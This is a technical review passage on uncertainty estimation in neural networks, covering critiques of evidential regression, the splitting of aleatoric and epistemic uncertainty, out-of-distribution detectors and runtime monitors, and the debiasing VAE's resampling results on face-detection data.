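*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) traces a separate fault in the regression method to its number of outputs. A Student's t distribution has three parameters, but the network sets them with four outputs, so different sets of outputs can describe exactly the same curve. In the example of the car 20 metres ahead, the curve stays the same if the predicted distance and α = 3 are fixed and the other two outputs change together.

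| ν | β | Squared width of the curve | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Penalty per metre of error, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.67 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 3 | 3.67 |

The NLL is the same in every row for every possible distance, so no amount of data could determine how the total of 4 square metres divides between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The data determine only the total. The penalty favours the row with the smallest ν, whatever the data, and in the limit all the uncertainty would count as epistemic. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, which applied the method to particle physics, describes the same ambiguity.

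A simpler test helps explain why the method worked in the depth experiment. Meinert and colleagues repeated Amini and colleagues' test of fitting the curve y = x³ to 1,000 noisy points, using 50 separately trained networks. The epistemic estimate rose outside the range of the training data, as Amini and colleagues had reported. During training, a large error reduces ν quickly, and this effect weakens as the fit improves, so the final ν depends mostly on how large the errors were in the first few passes. The epistemic estimate is therefore a by-product of how quickly the network learned each part of the curve.

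The aleatoric estimate peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the t distribution was much closer to 3.

Meinert and colleagues also revisited the depth task using the original code. The original epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the t distribution, which one would expect to reflect noise. They then trained an ordinary network to predict a variance, using the 1994 method, and found that longer training made its standard deviation less well calibrated but better at distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes. They suspect that a similar change explains the evidential network's success. If they are right, that success is not evidence that the method isolated epistemic uncertainty.

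*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses a separate problem from the ambiguity between the four outputs. It reports that the gradients shrink to zero where the network is very uncertain, so the network can't learn from those examples. The paper adds a term to the loss to keep the learning going.

### How far the proofs reach

Bengs and colleagues' first theorem, on losses without a penalty, is sound. They also argued that a penalty fails if λ is too large, because some uncertainty always remains, and if λ is too small, because the learner is then always certain. Shen and colleagues found an error in both proofs, which treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity. The claim about small λ does not survive, but the claim about large λ holds in a stronger form, since Shen and colleagues' formula leaves some uncertainty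 for every positive λ.

Bengs and colleagues' simulation is also weak evidence about a penalty added to each example. For the larger values of λ, the uncertainty fell steadily as the number of coin flips grew, and it was 8.19 bits both for 100 flips with λ = 1 and for 1,000 flips with λ = 10. A single penalty for the whole dataset would produce this pattern.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a standard for judging the estimates. Suppose we could draw many training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each. The spread of the networks' predictions for one input would show how much the prediction depends on the particular training data. Jürgens and colleagues argue that a second-order distribution should match this spread, though they do not claim that this is the only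 correct definition of epistemic uncertainty.

They tested this on an artificial problem with one input and two classes, where they could draw 100 new training sets. The evidential networks did not match the spread at any of six penalty weights from 0 to 0.5, inside or outside the range of the training data. Without a penalty, networks trained on the average loss became almost completely certain. Those trained on the loss of the average prediction, as in Amini and colleagues' method, gave very different estimates when retrained on the same data.

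Their theorem about penalties is weaker than these results. It shows that for any source of data, some λ and some input give a wrong estimate, which does not rule out good estimates from a well-chosen λ. It also covers only penalties that pull the output towards a fixed distribution, and Amini and colleagues' penalty does not do this.

| Work | Methods covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bengs and colleagues, first theorem | Classification, average loss, no penalty | Complete certainty at any sample size |
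| Shen and colleagues | Classification with several standard losses; some regression methods, but not Amini and colleagues' | A fixed spread that depends on λ |
| Meinert and colleagues | Amini and colleagues' regression method | The loss does not determine the four outputs |
| Jürgens and colleagues | Classification, regression and counts | Many solutions or complete certainty without a penalty; with one, a mismatch for some λ |

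### Using the scores as a ranking

Evidential scores can still be useful despite these proofs, as the critics themselves acknowledge. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only that those inputs score higher than familiar ones. A hospital that sends the 5% of scans with the highest uncertainty to a radiologist also needs only the relative order of the scores. Meinert and colleagues consider such heuristics "highly valuable" when a high score means that a person takes over.

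Meinert and colleagues also suggest a possible reason the scores often work despite the theoretical objection. The theorems describe the minimum of the loss, but a real network's final state depends on the path it takes during training. The network learns faster where it sees more examples, so the speed of learning may contain information about how much data it had. Nobody has shown, however, that the scores must work.

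Shen and colleagues offer a less favorable explanation, arguing that an evidential classifier works like an existing type of detector, which trains a network to produce large total scores on familiar inputs and small ones on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, they found that detection improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller λ raises the network's evidence target for familiar images without giving it any more information about them.

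A defence based on ranking holds only if the ranking is good. In Hofman and colleagues' 2026 tests on ImageNet, evidential models did worse than an ordinary single network at selective prediction.

Shen and colleagues' own remedy is to train the evidential network on other networks' predictions instead of on labels. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, and a single Dirichlet network then learns to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This answers the first objection, because the Dirichlet network now sees several predictive distributions for each input. Its epistemic uncertainty shrank as the data grew, and it was the best or nearly the best of the evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar pictures and at selective prediction. A prediction still takes only one run, but the developer must first train all the other networks.

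### Two coins and a blurred photograph

Even if a method produced a sound second-order distribution, we would still have to divide the uncertainty in two, and simple cases show how awkward that can be. Suppose we know that one coin is fair, while a second coin could have any bias, with every value equally likely. Both have a 50% chance of heads. A third coin has either two heads or two tails, and we don't know which.

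| Coin | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any bias equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy formula distinguishes the coins, but it counts only 0.28 bits of the second coin's uncertainty as epistemic, even though we know nothing about that coin's bias. Similarly, for the cat, dog and horse classifier with no evidence, it counted 1.20 of the 1.58 bits as aleatoric.

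The 0.72 bits are an average over all the biases the coin might have. Once we know the bias, the remaining uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. If the coin turns out to be fair, the aleatoric figure will rise from 0.72 to 1 as we flip it, though the coin has not changed. An aleatoric estimate thus depends partly on what we know, and on which biases we thought possible at the start. Wimmer and colleagues doubt the formula and, as Jürgens and colleagues note, also question whether total uncertainty should split into a sum of two parts at all.

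A camera that reads number plates might have a lens so poor that a 3 and an 8 look identical. If the two digits are equally common, a well-trained network will give each a 50% probability, and the formula counts this as 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. A better lens would remove nearly all of it, much as turning the part over does in Henning's inspection example.

The epistemic part can mislead as well. Suppose two networks have never seen a blurred plate, and one gives the 3 a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. As in the earlier table, the formula yields 0.53 bits of epistemic and 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. The operator then collects thousands of labelled blurred plates and retrains both networks. Both now give the 3 a probability of 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the total is still 1 bit, now all aleatoric, and the digit is no easier to read.

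More data reduced the term labelled epistemic uncertainty in the formula, as expected from its definition, but did not help with this plate. An operator deciding what to do would benefit more from an estimate of how much each available step, such as labelling more pictures, taking another photograph or asking a person, would improve the answer.

### Separation in practice

We can flip the same coin many times, but a training set seldom contains the same input twice. If a prediction is 5 metres off, the squared error of 25 could be 24 parts noise and 1 part ignorance, or the reverse. Meinert and colleagues point out that a single error can never determine the split. The method has to assume that noise varies smoothly between similar inputs, and it needs some prior knowledge of at least one of the two parts.

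They show how the two uncertainties can mix in an experiment with a flat line and one narrow spike, which their network was too simple to fit. The noise variance was 100 times greater to the right of the spike than to the left. Epistemic uncertainty should have been about equal on both sides, but the estimate was lopsided because noisy points cause large errors, which push ν down. Changing the loss to divide each error by the predicted width before applying the penalty made the estimate much more even. Amini and colleagues had tried a similar change after a reviewer thought their method confused the two uncertainties, and they reported a good separation on an artificial curve with the most noise in the middle. Both results come from small artificial problems.

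Researchers do not agree on how to measure epistemic uncertainty, either. Jürgens and colleagues list the amount of evidence, the mutual information, the variance and the entropy of the second-order distribution. The choice of measure can change which inputs rank as more uncertain. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters 28, 1 and 1 has a u of 0.10, and one with parameters 11, 11 and 11 has a u of 0.09, so by this measure the first is slightly more uncertain. But the variances of the three probabilities add up to 0.004 for the first and 0.020 for the second, nearly five times as much.

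In the broadest test of separation so far, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) rebuilt a wide range of estimators and compared them on ImageNet. These included Bayesian and evidential methods as well as methods that use a single ordinary network. No existing method produced a pair of estimators in which one responded only to aleatoric uncertainty and the other only to epistemic uncertainty.

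This does not rule out a later method that separates the two uncertainties, but for now a developer who sees a high "epistemic" score on a large image model cannot assume that more training data would lower it. Mucsányi and colleagues advise choosing an estimator for the task. They found that several methods do about equally well at general tasks such as predicting errors, while tasks that depend on a specific source of uncertainty remain harder.

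## Inputs unlike the training data

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs are of a kind that the training data did not contain, and detecting them may require a separate estimator. A classifier of cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a horse, as in the example from *Capsa Documentation*, has to label it "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with very high confidence.

The documentation contrasts the horse with two other difficult pictures. A blurred dog that people might label as a cat has high aleatoric uncertainty. A dog of a breed that the classifier has rarely seen has high epistemic uncertainty, because the features common to all dogs give a weaker signal than usual. Lolla and colleagues counted uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as epistemic too, which is reasonable because the model also lacks knowledge of horses. But the documentation's separate term, "vacuitic" uncertainty, is useful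 in practice because more pictures of the rare breed would help the classifier, while pictures of horses would help only if the developer also gave it a way to answer something other than "cat" or "dog".

Researchers call an unfamiliar input *near* OOD if it resembles the training data and *far* OOD if it does not. For the cat and dog classifier, a wolf would be near and a house number far. No fixed boundary separates the two, so researchers define them by choosing datasets. For networks trained on ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues use the collections SSB-hard and NINCO as near OOD, and photographs of nature and of textures as far OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a *semantic shift*, which introduces new classes such as the horse, from a *covariate shift*, which changes how the input looks but not its correct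 label, as in a cartoon of a cat.

### Rebuilding the input

Capsa's VAE wrapper measures how well a network can rebuild its input. The *encoder*, which is the network's own feature extractor, compresses the picture into a short list of numbers. For each number it outputs a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a random value from that normal distribution. The decoder, which reverses the extractor's layers where possible, turns the list back into a picture. The risk estimate for a new input is the mean squared error over its d pixel values:

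R = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If four pixels have values of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and the decoder returns 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, the estimate is (0.01 + 0.04)/4 = 0.0125.

The method relies on the network being able to rebuild only the kinds of picture it trained on, but the loss doesn't enforce this. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the training pairs all contain two equal numbers between 0 and 1. A network could compress each pair to its average and rebuild it by repeating that average. It would rebuild (0.4, 0.6), which is close to the training data, as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.01. It would rebuild (100, 100) with no error, even though that pair is far from all the training data.

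Simple pictures raise a similar problem, because they contain little detail for the decoder to get wrong. If a decoder returned the average training picture for every input, its error would depend only on how much the pictures vary around that average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, give the pixel variances of CIFAR-10 and of a set of house-number photographs. If both sets had the same average picture, this decoder's total squared error would average 189 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on the house numbers, so the house numbers would seem more familiar. A trained decoder is much more accurate, but it may still rebuild a smooth, unfamiliar picture with less error than a familiar one full of fur and leaves. In Lolla and colleagues' depth experiment, the VAE was the weakest of the wrappers at telling outdoor scenes from indoor ones.

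### The likelihood of a picture

A *generative model* learns a probability density p(x) over the inputs themselves. This seems to allow a more direct test, in which the system gives no answer if p(x) is too low. The test assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a lower density than familiar ones.

A *flow* is a generative model that computes the density exactly. It applies an invertible function f that turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, z. Training adjusts f so that these lists follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The density of a picture is then

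log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under the simple distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely picture.

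| Training set | New pictures from the same set | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both flows gave the unfamiliar pictures a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A detector based on these likelihoods would tend to reject CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles before house numbers. The same reversal occurred in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts pixels one at a time, and averaging five flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher likelihood.

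Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal to the smaller variance of the house-number images. Suppose a model has correctly learned that a quantity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, its log density is −x²/2, which averages −0.5 over familiar data. Over data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages −0.125, which is higher because those data lie closer to the peak.

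For pictures, let p* be the distribution of the training data and q another distribution with the same mean. Then

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and the Σs are the covariance matrices. Near a peak, H is negative. If q also has the smaller variance, the product is positive and q gets the higher likelihood. The house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For flows that stretch space by the same amount everywhere, the formula predicts the reversal for almost any setting of the weights, so more training would not remove it.

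The formula is a crude approximation, but the researchers tested its prediction that pictures with lower variance get higher likelihoods. Fading pictures towards grey, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 flow.

A high density also doesn't mean that a picture is typical. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), which reported the same result for house numbers, points out that density alone doesn't show where most of the probability lies. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units (√3,072) away. A detector could instead check whether an input's density is typical of the training data. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the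 choice between them can be arbitrary.

They also argue that even a perfect density would not be enough. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar numbers follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with variance 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution. But under the unfamiliar distribution, the density at 2 is 7.4 times as high as under the familiar one, and the density at −2 is only 0.0025 times as high. Ranking inputs by the familiar density alone gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them by the ratio of the two densities gives 0.92.

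Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method, not just a fix for the house-number problem. But a ratio needs a density for the unfamiliar inputs, and a developer usually has to guess what those inputs will be.

### Distance between features

Distance methods compare the network's features instead of the pixels. To use the *Mahalanobis distance*, the developer runs the training pictures through the trained feature extractor. They then calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within the classes. The risk estimate for a new input with features h is its squared distance to the nearest class:

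R = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the horse differs from the nearest class, dog, by 2 on each. A difference of 2 is ordinary for the first feature, which adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, but extreme for the second, which adds 2²/0.25 = 16.

The Mahalanobis distance method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same spread in every class. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* describes the method as among the most effective for ImageNet but reports that its performance varies significantly between networks. The paper attributes this to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the assumption. Scaling every vector to the same length reduces the problem.

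Two other methods, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) and SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), also change how the network learns its features. DDU fits a separate normal distribution to each class and treats a low total density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises as the features move away from those of the training data. Both need only one run per prediction, and both assume that inputs far from the training data will have features far from those of the training data.

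To help keep different inputs distinguishable, DDU and SNGP limit the size of the weights in a *residual* network, where each layer outputs x + r(x). Suppose the limit ensures that r changes by at most half the distance between two inputs. Inputs 1 unit apart will then be between 0.5 and 1.5 units apart after the layer, so the layer cannot map them to the same point. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could shrink the distance to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. It also applies only to distances between pixel values, which may be small for a brown horse and a brown dog in the same pose.

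An ordinary classifier can give new objects the same features as objects it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Even when the features contain the difference, the distance may give it too little weight. With four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best detected a particular set of unfamiliar pictures. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose the directions, and directions chosen for one set worked worse on others.

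How well a detector works also depends on what the network has learned to look for. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images with added ink marks. One feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.82 when the marks resembled the part of the image that the network relied on, but 0.56 when they looked different. One might have expected the different-looking marks to be easier to detect.

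A developer can't choose a detector from a ranking based on one network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and attributes more than 20% of the variance in detection performance to the particular pairing of model and detector. For networks with elaborate training methods, it recommends detectors based on distances or feature statistics, which are typically more stable.

### Whether the detectors ask the right question

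Li and colleagues conclude that small adjustments cannot fix a detector built on an ordinary classifier. A distance score indicates whether the features are unusual, and softmax confidence indicates whether the network's prediction is split among the classes it knows. Neither directly indicates whether the input came from a different distribution.

Their experiments show softmax confidence failing on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Some ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence-based scores could barely separate these familiar pictures from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which were unfamiliar, received about the same confidence as familiar ones. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

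One way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another method, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection on most tests with new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.

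Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. To estimate how much of the error no detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a near-OOD test was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

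Li and colleagues' argument against epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. They reason that with unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a Bayesian model would become certain of its weights even though it had never seen a horse. This happened in their experiment, which fitted a Laplace approximation to a linear last layer on fixed features. Enough data can determine all the weights of such a layer. In a more flexible network, many settings of the weights could give the same predictions for every cat and dog but different predictions for horses, so the epistemic uncertainty need not disappear. A practical ensemble may still miss this uncertainty if all its members learn similar features.

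Some apparent failures of detectors come from badly constructed tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network and the detector had both trained on memos. When Balachandran retrained both without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

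This mistake does not account for Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found the warning sign in only one, where the pair was naturally difficult and the test was not faulty. In 19 tests without the mistake, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only to familiar data could not match that performance. The information needed to separate the examples was often present, but these detectors could not identify which part of it mattered.

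### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that users often need to know whether a prediction is wrong, rather than whether the input is unusual. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues had already made this case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They call an input *out of model scope* if a given network gets it wrong, and argue that researchers should judge safety monitors by how well they catch such inputs.

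In one example, doubling the brightness of the pictures reduces a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%.

| Pictures | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened | 804 | 196 |

If brightened pictures count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects all of them, including 804 that the network classified correctly, and accepts all the originals, including 63 that the network misclassified. It is also unclear whether the brightened pictures should count as OOD, while it is usually clearer whether a prediction is wrong. Accuracy is 55% at three times the original brightness and 38% at four times, with no obvious point at which the pictures stop being familiar.

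Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 OOD datasets with two types of network. They found that very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety and did not show which monitor caught errors best. In ImageNet tests by Hofman and colleagues, a single network did well at selective prediction but not at far-OOD detection, which also suggests that these are different tasks. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) describes a similar division in the research between detecting new classes and detecting failures.

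Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report do not count as failures if the monitor's goal is to catch errors. Such a monitor should flag a familiar but ambiguous ImageNet picture if the network is likely to mislabel it, and accept a cartoon cat that the network recognises. The horse is still a problem, because every answer the cat and dog classifier can give is wrong. If the horse has the same features as a dog, a monitor that relies on those features will miss the error, whatever its goal.

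A system can also monitor for several problems separately. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for a network that locates the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The first tests whether the system is operating in the conditions its engineers specified, the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether the network is behaving abnormally. A night landing might fail the first check if the engineers designed the system only for daylight. An image of a runway with unusual markings might pass the first check but fail the second.

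The third check is for images that look normal but the network misreads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests checking whether an image activates the internal features that the network normally uses for its prediction. If it does not, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks valid and the output has high confidence.

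## Representation bias in the training data

Training examples cover feature space unevenly, so a picture of a familiar kind can still have few close neighbours in the training set. Capsa measures this uneven density as representation bias. In driving data, for example, Lolla and colleagues note that straight roads in sunlight with no traffic outnumber any other combination of conditions.

Suppose a face detector's training set has equal numbers of face and non-face images, but only 50 of its 5,000 faces are in dim light. If the developer doubles the set in the same proportions, epistemic uncertainty should fall because the network now has 100 dim faces to learn from. The representation bias stays the same because dim faces still make up 1% of all faces. Neither quantity measures error rates, so the developer has to test the detector on enough labelled faces of both kinds to learn whether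 it misses dim faces more often than bright ones.

Capsa estimates the density with a histogram or with a *kernel* method, which places a small smooth bump on every training example and adds the bumps up. When the input is a single number, as in the exercise from MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, the histogram wrapper divides the range into 20 bins and counts the examples in each. Photographs have too many pixels for this, so Capsa uses the features from the network's second-to-last layer or the compressed features of a VAE. Which examples look rare then depends on the choice of features. If a classifier gives dim and bright faces the same features, the dim ones will not look rare, even if there are very few of them.

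### The debiasing VAE

Before they founded Themis AI, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus helped develop an algorithm that uses these densities to change how a network trains. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019) called it the debiasing VAE and applied it to face detection in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*. They called the VAE's compressed features *latent features*. Unlike an ordinary VAE, the debiasing VAE also predicts whether a picture shows a face.

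The latent features need no labels. Changing one feature at a time altered the skin tone, gender, hair or head direction of the reconstructed faces. Images without a face contribute only to the classification loss, so the latent features describe variation among faces.

At the start of each pass through the data, the algorithm runs the training faces through the encoder and builds a separate histogram, Q̂ᵢ, for each latent feature. It then gives each face x a sampling weight:

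W(x) ∝ Πᵢ 1 / (Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ(x)) + α)

Here zᵢ(x) is the face's value for feature i, and Q̂ᵢ is the share of faces in the same bin. The algorithm draws its training batches with these weights, so faces with rare features appear more often. It updates these sampling weights on every pass because the latent features change as the network learns.

The constant α controls the strength of the correction. Suppose two features each have a common value, found in 80% of faces, and a rare value, found in the other 20%. When α is 0, a face with both rare values gets 16 times the weight of a face with both common values. The ratio falls to 9 when α is 0.1 and to 2.25 when α is 1. When α is very large, all faces have nearly the same weight.

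### What multiplying the histograms loses

The formula multiplies the histograms as if the features were independent. In a set of 100 faces, suppose 80 are brightly lit and 80 look at the camera. If lighting and direction were independent, 64 faces would be brightly lit and looking at the camera, 16 brightly lit and turned away, 16 dimly lit and looking at the camera, and 4 dimly lit and turned away. With α at 0, each group would then get exactly a quarter of the draws.

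Now suppose that dim faces are nearly always turned away. The separate histograms are unchanged, but the combinations are very different.

| Faces | Actual number | Number implied by multiplying | Share of draws, multiplied histograms | Share of draws, joint histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, looking at the camera | 79 | 64 | 20% | 25% |
| Bright, turned away | 1 | 16 | 1% | 25% |
| Dim, looking at the camera | 1 | 16 | 1% | 25% |
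| Dim, turned away | 19 | 4 | 78% | 25% |

The two rarest combinations each get 1% of the draws, the same as with no correction. The dim faces turned away get 78%, although there are only 19 of them. Representation bias concerns combinations of features, but this calculation counts one feature at a time.

A joint histogram would avoid the error, but it is impractical with many features. The code in MIT Introduction to Deep Learning's *Debiasing Facial Detection Systems* (2026) uses 100 latent features with 10 bins each, which requires 1,000 bins in separate histograms. A joint histogram would need 10¹⁰⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. In the example, it would also give a quarter of the draws to a single photograph, which the network might memorise. The VAE's KL term encourages independent features but does not guarantee them, so the approximation should be better in practice than in this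 example.

Multiplying over many features can also produce extreme weights. If one face is 10% more common than another on each of 100 features, and α is 0, the rarer face's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰ (about 14,000) times as large. The course code, unlike the paper, uses only the feature on which a face is rarest. In the table's example, this would give 47% of the draws to the dim faces turned away and about 2% to each of the two rarest combinations.

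### Results on the Gender Shades faces

Amini and colleagues trained their detectors on 200,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA and 200,000 ImageNet pictures without people. They tested the detectors on the faces that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had collected for Gender Shades, a 2018 study of errors in commercial face analysis. According to MuckRock's *Researchers propose two approaches to reining in facial recognition bias*, this set contains 1,270 photographs of legislators from three African and three European countries. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by skin tone and gender and trained each version of the detector five times.

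| Training | Variance between groups | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 28.84 | 5.4 | 95.13 |
| α = 0.1 | 25.43 | 5.0 | 95.84 |
| α = 0.05 | 18.08 | 4.3 | 96.47 |
| α = 0.01 | 9.49 | 3.1 | 97.13 |
| α = 0.001 | 9.43 | 3.1 | 97.36 |

The detector without debiasing also lacked the decoder, so the difference between the first two rows could come from either change. The other four rows differ only in α, which makes them better evidence that resampling helped.

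Amini and colleagues give the accuracy for each group only in a chart. Light-skinned men had the highest accuracy with and without debiasing, and it hardly changed. Accuracy for dark-skinned men rose significantly as α fell, but it "never reached the accuracy of light males". A variance of 28.84 across four accuracies means the best and worst differ by at least 9 percentage points, and a variance of 9.43 means they differ by at least 5.

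All the test pictures show faces, so accuracy here means the share of faces the detector found. A detector that labelled everything a face would score 100% for every group, with no variance. The researchers tracked accuracy on a separate set that included pictures without faces, but the comparison between groups does not cover false alarms.

In 2025, MIT News wrote that the researchers had shown that the algorithm "eliminated bias". The paper does not support this, because it defines an unbiased classifier as one with zero variance between groups, and the variance fell by about two-thirds. Engadget's *MIT automatically reduces racist biases in face detection* (2019) reported a 60% reduction and added that the technology would not necessarily remove all biases. MIT News also described the algorithm as generating new samples, but according to the paper it resamples existing photographs and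 uses no artificial data.

Repeating a photograph adds no new information about how people look. Amini and colleagues attribute the remaining gap for dark-skinned men to the small number of examples and suggest that a larger dataset might help. MuckRock points out that resampling an existing collection makes it more representative but smaller. In the table of 100 faces, 78% of the draws come from 19 photographs.

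How well resampling works also depends on which examples it repeats. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), a study of face recognition, removed half the people in an ethnic group from the training data and reports better results for the group when the remaining half was the most representative of it. The debiasing VAE gives an unusual photograph extra weight even if it is a poor example of its group, or is unusual only because someone cropped it badly.

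### Capsa's analysis of CelebA

Lolla and colleagues later used Capsa's VAE and histogram wrappers on a detector trained with CelebA faces and ImageNet pictures. The faces Capsa rated as rarest often had darker skin, were in dimmer light or did not look at the camera. The common faces had lighter skin and hair, and their head positions varied less.

The detector's accuracy also rose with density. Rarity may cause the errors at low density, but dim light and turned heads can also make faces hard to detect, however many such photographs the training set contains, so the trend alone is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

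Many of the faces with the highest epistemic uncertainty had coloured lighting, masks, sunglasses or hats, which obscured the features that the network needed. The highest-uncertainty faces were not simply the rarest ones, so a developer who collected more photographs only where density was low could miss some of the high-uncertainty faces.

Lolla and colleagues report that the feature combinations of dark-skinned men make up 1.49% of the dataset and those of dark-skinned women 8.18%. They do not explain how they identified skin tone. CelebA has a label for pale skin, but *TARA* (2020) had to estimate skin tone from the pixels and warns that bright lights make many celebrities look paler than they are. The direction of the imbalance is more certain than the exact shares. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) measured skin colour in CelebAMask-HQ, a related collection, and also found that light skin was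 over-represented.

If the 1.49% figure is right, CelebA's roughly 200,000 photographs include about 3,000 of dark-skinned men. For these to make up a quarter of the training samples, each would have to be drawn about 17 times as often as before. Lolla and colleagues propose resampling with Capsa's density estimates but don't report results from before and after resampling.

### Rare does not always mean badly served

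According to MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, most faces in CelebA are of light-skinned women, but the 2019 detector was most accurate on light-skinned men.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Images taken from the front outnumbered those taken from behind by more than five to one in the test set, but the classifier did better on images taken from behind, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.85. Radiologists also prefer images taken from behind for this diagnosis, because the heart looks larger in images taken from the front.

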